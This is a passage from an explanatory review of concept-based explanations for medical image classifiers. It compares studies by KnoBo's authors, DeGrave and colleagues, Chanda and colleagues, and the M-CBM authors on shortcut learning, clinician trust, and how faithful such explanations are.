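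When the source dataset predicted the diagnosis, the ordinary network learned almost nothing except to recognize the source. KnoBo did better on all ten reversed sets, by an average of 41.8 percentage points on x-rays and 22.9 on skin images. On unconfounded test sets, it did slightly worse than the best other model on x-rays (73.1% compared with 74.7%) and moderately worse than ViT-L/14 on skin images (78.1% compared with 84.3%).

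However, KnoBo scored below 50% on the reversed sets for age and position, so it must still have been using the shortcut. A shortcut can affect the concept detectors even when no concept in the vocabulary mentions it. For example, some signs are more common in older patients, and a detector for such a sign may also respond to other effects of age.

Further comparisons suggest that the detectors contributed more to the improvement than the medical texts did. When GPT-4 generated the concepts without any documents, average accuracy on the confounded sets (the mean of the "same" and "reversed" scores) was 72.9% on x-rays and 78.4% on skin images, compared with 74.3% and 78.3% for PubMed concepts. Replacing the detectors with similarity scores from a medical version of CLIP lowered overall accuracy, which also includes the unconfounded sets, from 73.7% to 69.9% on x-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4%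 on skin images.

Yang and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the data used for the concept detectors, then added a linear classifier without a bottleneck. On the reversed x-ray sets it averaged 55.1%, close to KnoBo's 58.8%, and for age it did better (53.8% against 38.8%). Much of the gain on x-rays therefore seems to come from the extra data rather than from using named concepts. On skin images KnoBo had a clearer advantage, 70.5% against 59.1%.

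Two medical students rated samples of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 4. For x-rays, the PubMed concepts scored 3.70 for relevance but only 2.77 for whether someone could verify them from the image. The concepts GPT-4 generated scored slightly higher on both (3.83 and 3.03). The students rated only the words, so their ratings do not show that the detector for "ground-glass opacity" responds to ground-glass opacity.

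Testing a classifier on data where a shortcut is reversed gives good indirect evidence about what it uses. If accuracy stays high when the correlation between patients' sex and the label is reversed, sex cannot be driving most of the predictions. But this does not show that the classifier relies instead on the concepts in a particular explanation.

### Describing what changed a classifier's output

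All the approaches so far begin with words and then look for them in images. In a 2023 audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead began by finding image changes that altered a classifier's output, and then asked dermatologists to describe those changes.

DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers that separate melanomas from similar-looking lesions. Two came from smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection) and two from academic work (DeepDerm and ModelDerm). The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, imitated the winner of a public competition. For each classifier, they trained image generators to produce two realistic variants of a real picture, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. They modified an existing technique so that the generator learned to change only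 what affected the classifier's output. Comparing the two variants also helped isolate these changes, because any flaw that the generator always introduces should appear in both.

Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without being told which variant the classifier considered malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then wrote down in their own words every difference they noticed. They evaluated thousands of images across the study.

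Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. Some classifiers responded to atypical pigment networks or to a blue-white veil, both on the seven-point checklist. But the dermatologists also recorded differences outside the lesion, such as brown spots, hair, skin texture and a pinker background. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing that dermatologists commonly use such background features as signs.

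The same feature could have opposite effects in different classifiers. A pinker picture made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. To check this without a generator, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 real images by a fixed formula and recorded the outputs. The outputs moved in the same directions as they had with the generated pairs, and the largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. This is strong evidence because the test doesn't depend on how a dermatologist interprets "pink" or how a generator renders it.

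If the dermatologists had only been able to tick the seven checklist signs, they could not have recorded the pinker background. They might have reported the most similar sign on the list or left the change out. The explanation would then have attributed Scanoma's output only to signs on the checklist. Starting from the classifier's behaviour helps avoid this error, because clinicians can record any change they notice that affects the output, even if no textbook mentions it.

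This order of work has its own weaknesses. People may miss a subtle change that strongly affects the classifier's output, or describe only the familiar part of a larger change. How often the dermatologists mentioned a feature also depends on how common and visible it is, so the count does not measure the size of the feature's effect. A generator may also alter two things together. In many pairs the background skin was darker in the malignant variant, but DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or to lighting. Both possibilities worried them because either could make a classifier less reliable for patients with dark skin.

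Agreement with the dermatologists did not indicate accuracy either. Scanoma's choice of which picture in a pair looked malignant matched theirs most often, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanomas.

### Trust in explanations that use clinicians' own terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, studied how concept-based explanations affect the people who read them. Their system predicts which melanoma and nevus signs a lesion has, using a list that dermatologists approved. If it detects at least two melanoma signs, it diagnoses melanoma. It then names the signs and outlines the regions where it detected them.

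The signs determine the diagnosis by a fixed rule, so the explanation correctly shows which scores led to it. It is less certain that the scores track the signs, because the annotators already knew the diagnosis. To avoid losing data to misdiagnoses, Chanda and colleagues told fourteen dermatologists the correct diagnosis for 3,611 images and asked them to explain it in their annotations. A dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may well find an atypical network that they would otherwise have called regular.

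One criterion on the list, "melanoma simulator," describes a nevus that looks like melanoma, so nobody can apply it confidently without knowing that the lesion is a nevus. One annotator chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the system's most common explanation for them. Although the term came from experts, citing it as a reason for diagnosing a nevus adds almost nothing to the diagnosis.

The study with readers had three phases:

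- In phase 1, clinicians diagnosed images without help and marked the signs they saw.
- In phase 2, they also received the system's diagnosis.
- In phase 3, they received both the diagnosis and the explanation.

The 116 clinicians who took part had a balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, of 66.2% in phase 1 and 72.3% in phase 2. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($P = 0.34$). The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was 12.25% higher with explanations than with the system's diagnosis alone, and their trust in the system was 17.52% higher. Both increases were statistically significant.

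A later experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes, and explanations improved balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over a system that gave none. Explanations may therefore be somewhat useful to dermatologists, but this does not show whether they are faithful.

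Trust is poor evidence of faithfulness because the clinicians saw only the image, the diagnosis and the explanation, none of which shows how the network computed its scores. If the system had just listed the usual signs of whichever diagnosis it gave, the list would often have fit the image, and trust might have risen just as much. Chanda and colleagues did not test this, so we can't tell from their results whether the explanations clinicians trusted were accurate or only plausible.

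Clinicians also trusted the system more when they agreed with its diagnosis, giving an average rating of 7.55 out of 10, compared with 4.8 when they disagreed. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was slightly higher if the system named the signs that the clinician had already chosen (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi the correlation was weakly negative, perhaps because many clinicians rejected the term "melanoma simulator". People seem to trust an explanation more when it matches their own reasoning, and a circular explanation can also match it.

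More trust is not an improvement when the system is wrong. Clinicians agreed with its errors 63.0% of the time in phase 2 and 67.9% in phase 3. The increase was not statistically significant, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 11, so the study can't rule out that explanations make clinicians more likely to accept errors. Readers of the bedroom and corn-field explanations often failed to recognise the concepts. Clinicians know the medical terms but disagree about when to apply them.

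Chanda and colleagues offer further evidence that their system has learned what dermatologists look for. Its choice of signs overlapped with the clinicians' by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the overlap between two clinicians (0.28). They call this strong alignment, but it looks strong mostly because the clinicians agreed so little with each other. The system's heat maps also concentrated on the lesion much more than those of an ordinary network. But training had rewarded the system for heat maps that matched the regions dermatologists outlined, which partly explains this result.

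### The case for taking the concepts from the model

Some researchers object to starting from any outside vocabulary, because a list of clinical signs cannot describe a pattern that a network has learned to use but no dermatologist has named. Chanda and colleagues accept this limitation when they guide their system towards human terms. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, published in 2026, argues that concepts fixed in advance may also predict the class poorly or be impossible to learn from the available images. Its method, M-CBM, therefore takes the concepts from the trained network, has a multimodal model name them, and builds a new classifier on them.

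The paper adds that people may be able to learn from concepts that a machine has discovered. It cites a study that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. In medicine, a new visual sign of melanoma could be more useful than another detector for a known sign.

The table gives class accuracy when, on average, five concepts account for 95% of the contributions to a class score. This version of VLG-CBM searches for every concept in every image, which closes the leak that had let nonsense words succeed. The table omits its ImageNet result because the labelling would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor.

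| Dataset | Original network | M-CBM | VLG-CBM | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 58.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Skin lesions, balanced accuracy | 75.4% | 70.1% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | not available | 62.2% |

M-CBM has the highest accuracy of the concept models in every row, and it needed only 73 concepts for the skin lesions. Its detectors were also better at predicting their own concepts. On skin images they scored 80.6%, compared with 73.4% for VLG-CBM, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The competing methods used language-model vocabularies that included phrases such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report", which no detector could find in a picture of a lesion.

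These results are a good argument against letting a language model guess the vocabulary. They provide much less evidence about vocabularies from clinicians, because none of the competing models used one. Chanda and colleagues' system did use one, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network of the same design. Telling melanomas from nevi is easier than sorting lesions into seven classes, but an expert vocabulary evidently does not have to reduce accuracy.

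Taking concepts from the network does not settle what they mean either. M-CBM's concepts for ordinary moles included some terms for skin tone. The paper suggests that highlighting the skin around the mole led the naming model to overinterpret it. That may be right, but DeGrave and colleagues found that other skin classifiers respond to the background. Changing the colour of the surrounding skin and recording the output would help to distinguish a bad name from a real shortcut, which is not possible from the list of concepts alone.

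Andreas Hotho, a computer scientist who did not work on M-CBM, told Engineers Ireland that it offers a path towards explanations more faithful to the model. This seems fair about where the concepts come from, but as with other post-hoc CBMs, the explanations describe a new classifier, not the original. M-CBM's lead author, Antonio De Santis, acknowledges in the same article that uninterpretable models still perform better.

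### Where expert independence stops helping

A hospital that wants to explain an existing melanoma classifier with the seven-point checklist could combine the strengths of these approaches. It could collect new images and ask several dermatologists to mark the checklist's signs without telling them the diagnosis. This would avoid two of the most direct routes to a circular explanation: choosing the words to fit the classifier and copying the labels from the diagnosis.

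Medical vocabularies do not guarantee valid detectors. For example, surgeons sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion, and the "irregular streaks" detector might learn to respond to the ink.

Even if the detector is valid, the classifier may not use streaks. A dermatologist can correctly point to streaks in a melanoma that the classifier recognised by its colour. As with the yellow belly and the watermark, the hospital would have to edit images to check both.

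The classifier might also rely on the ink itself, which is not on the checklist. Labelling the seven signs more carefully would not reveal this. Researchers would have to look for changes that affect the classifier's output, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and let dermatologists describe them in terms outside the checklist, such as "purple pen marks".
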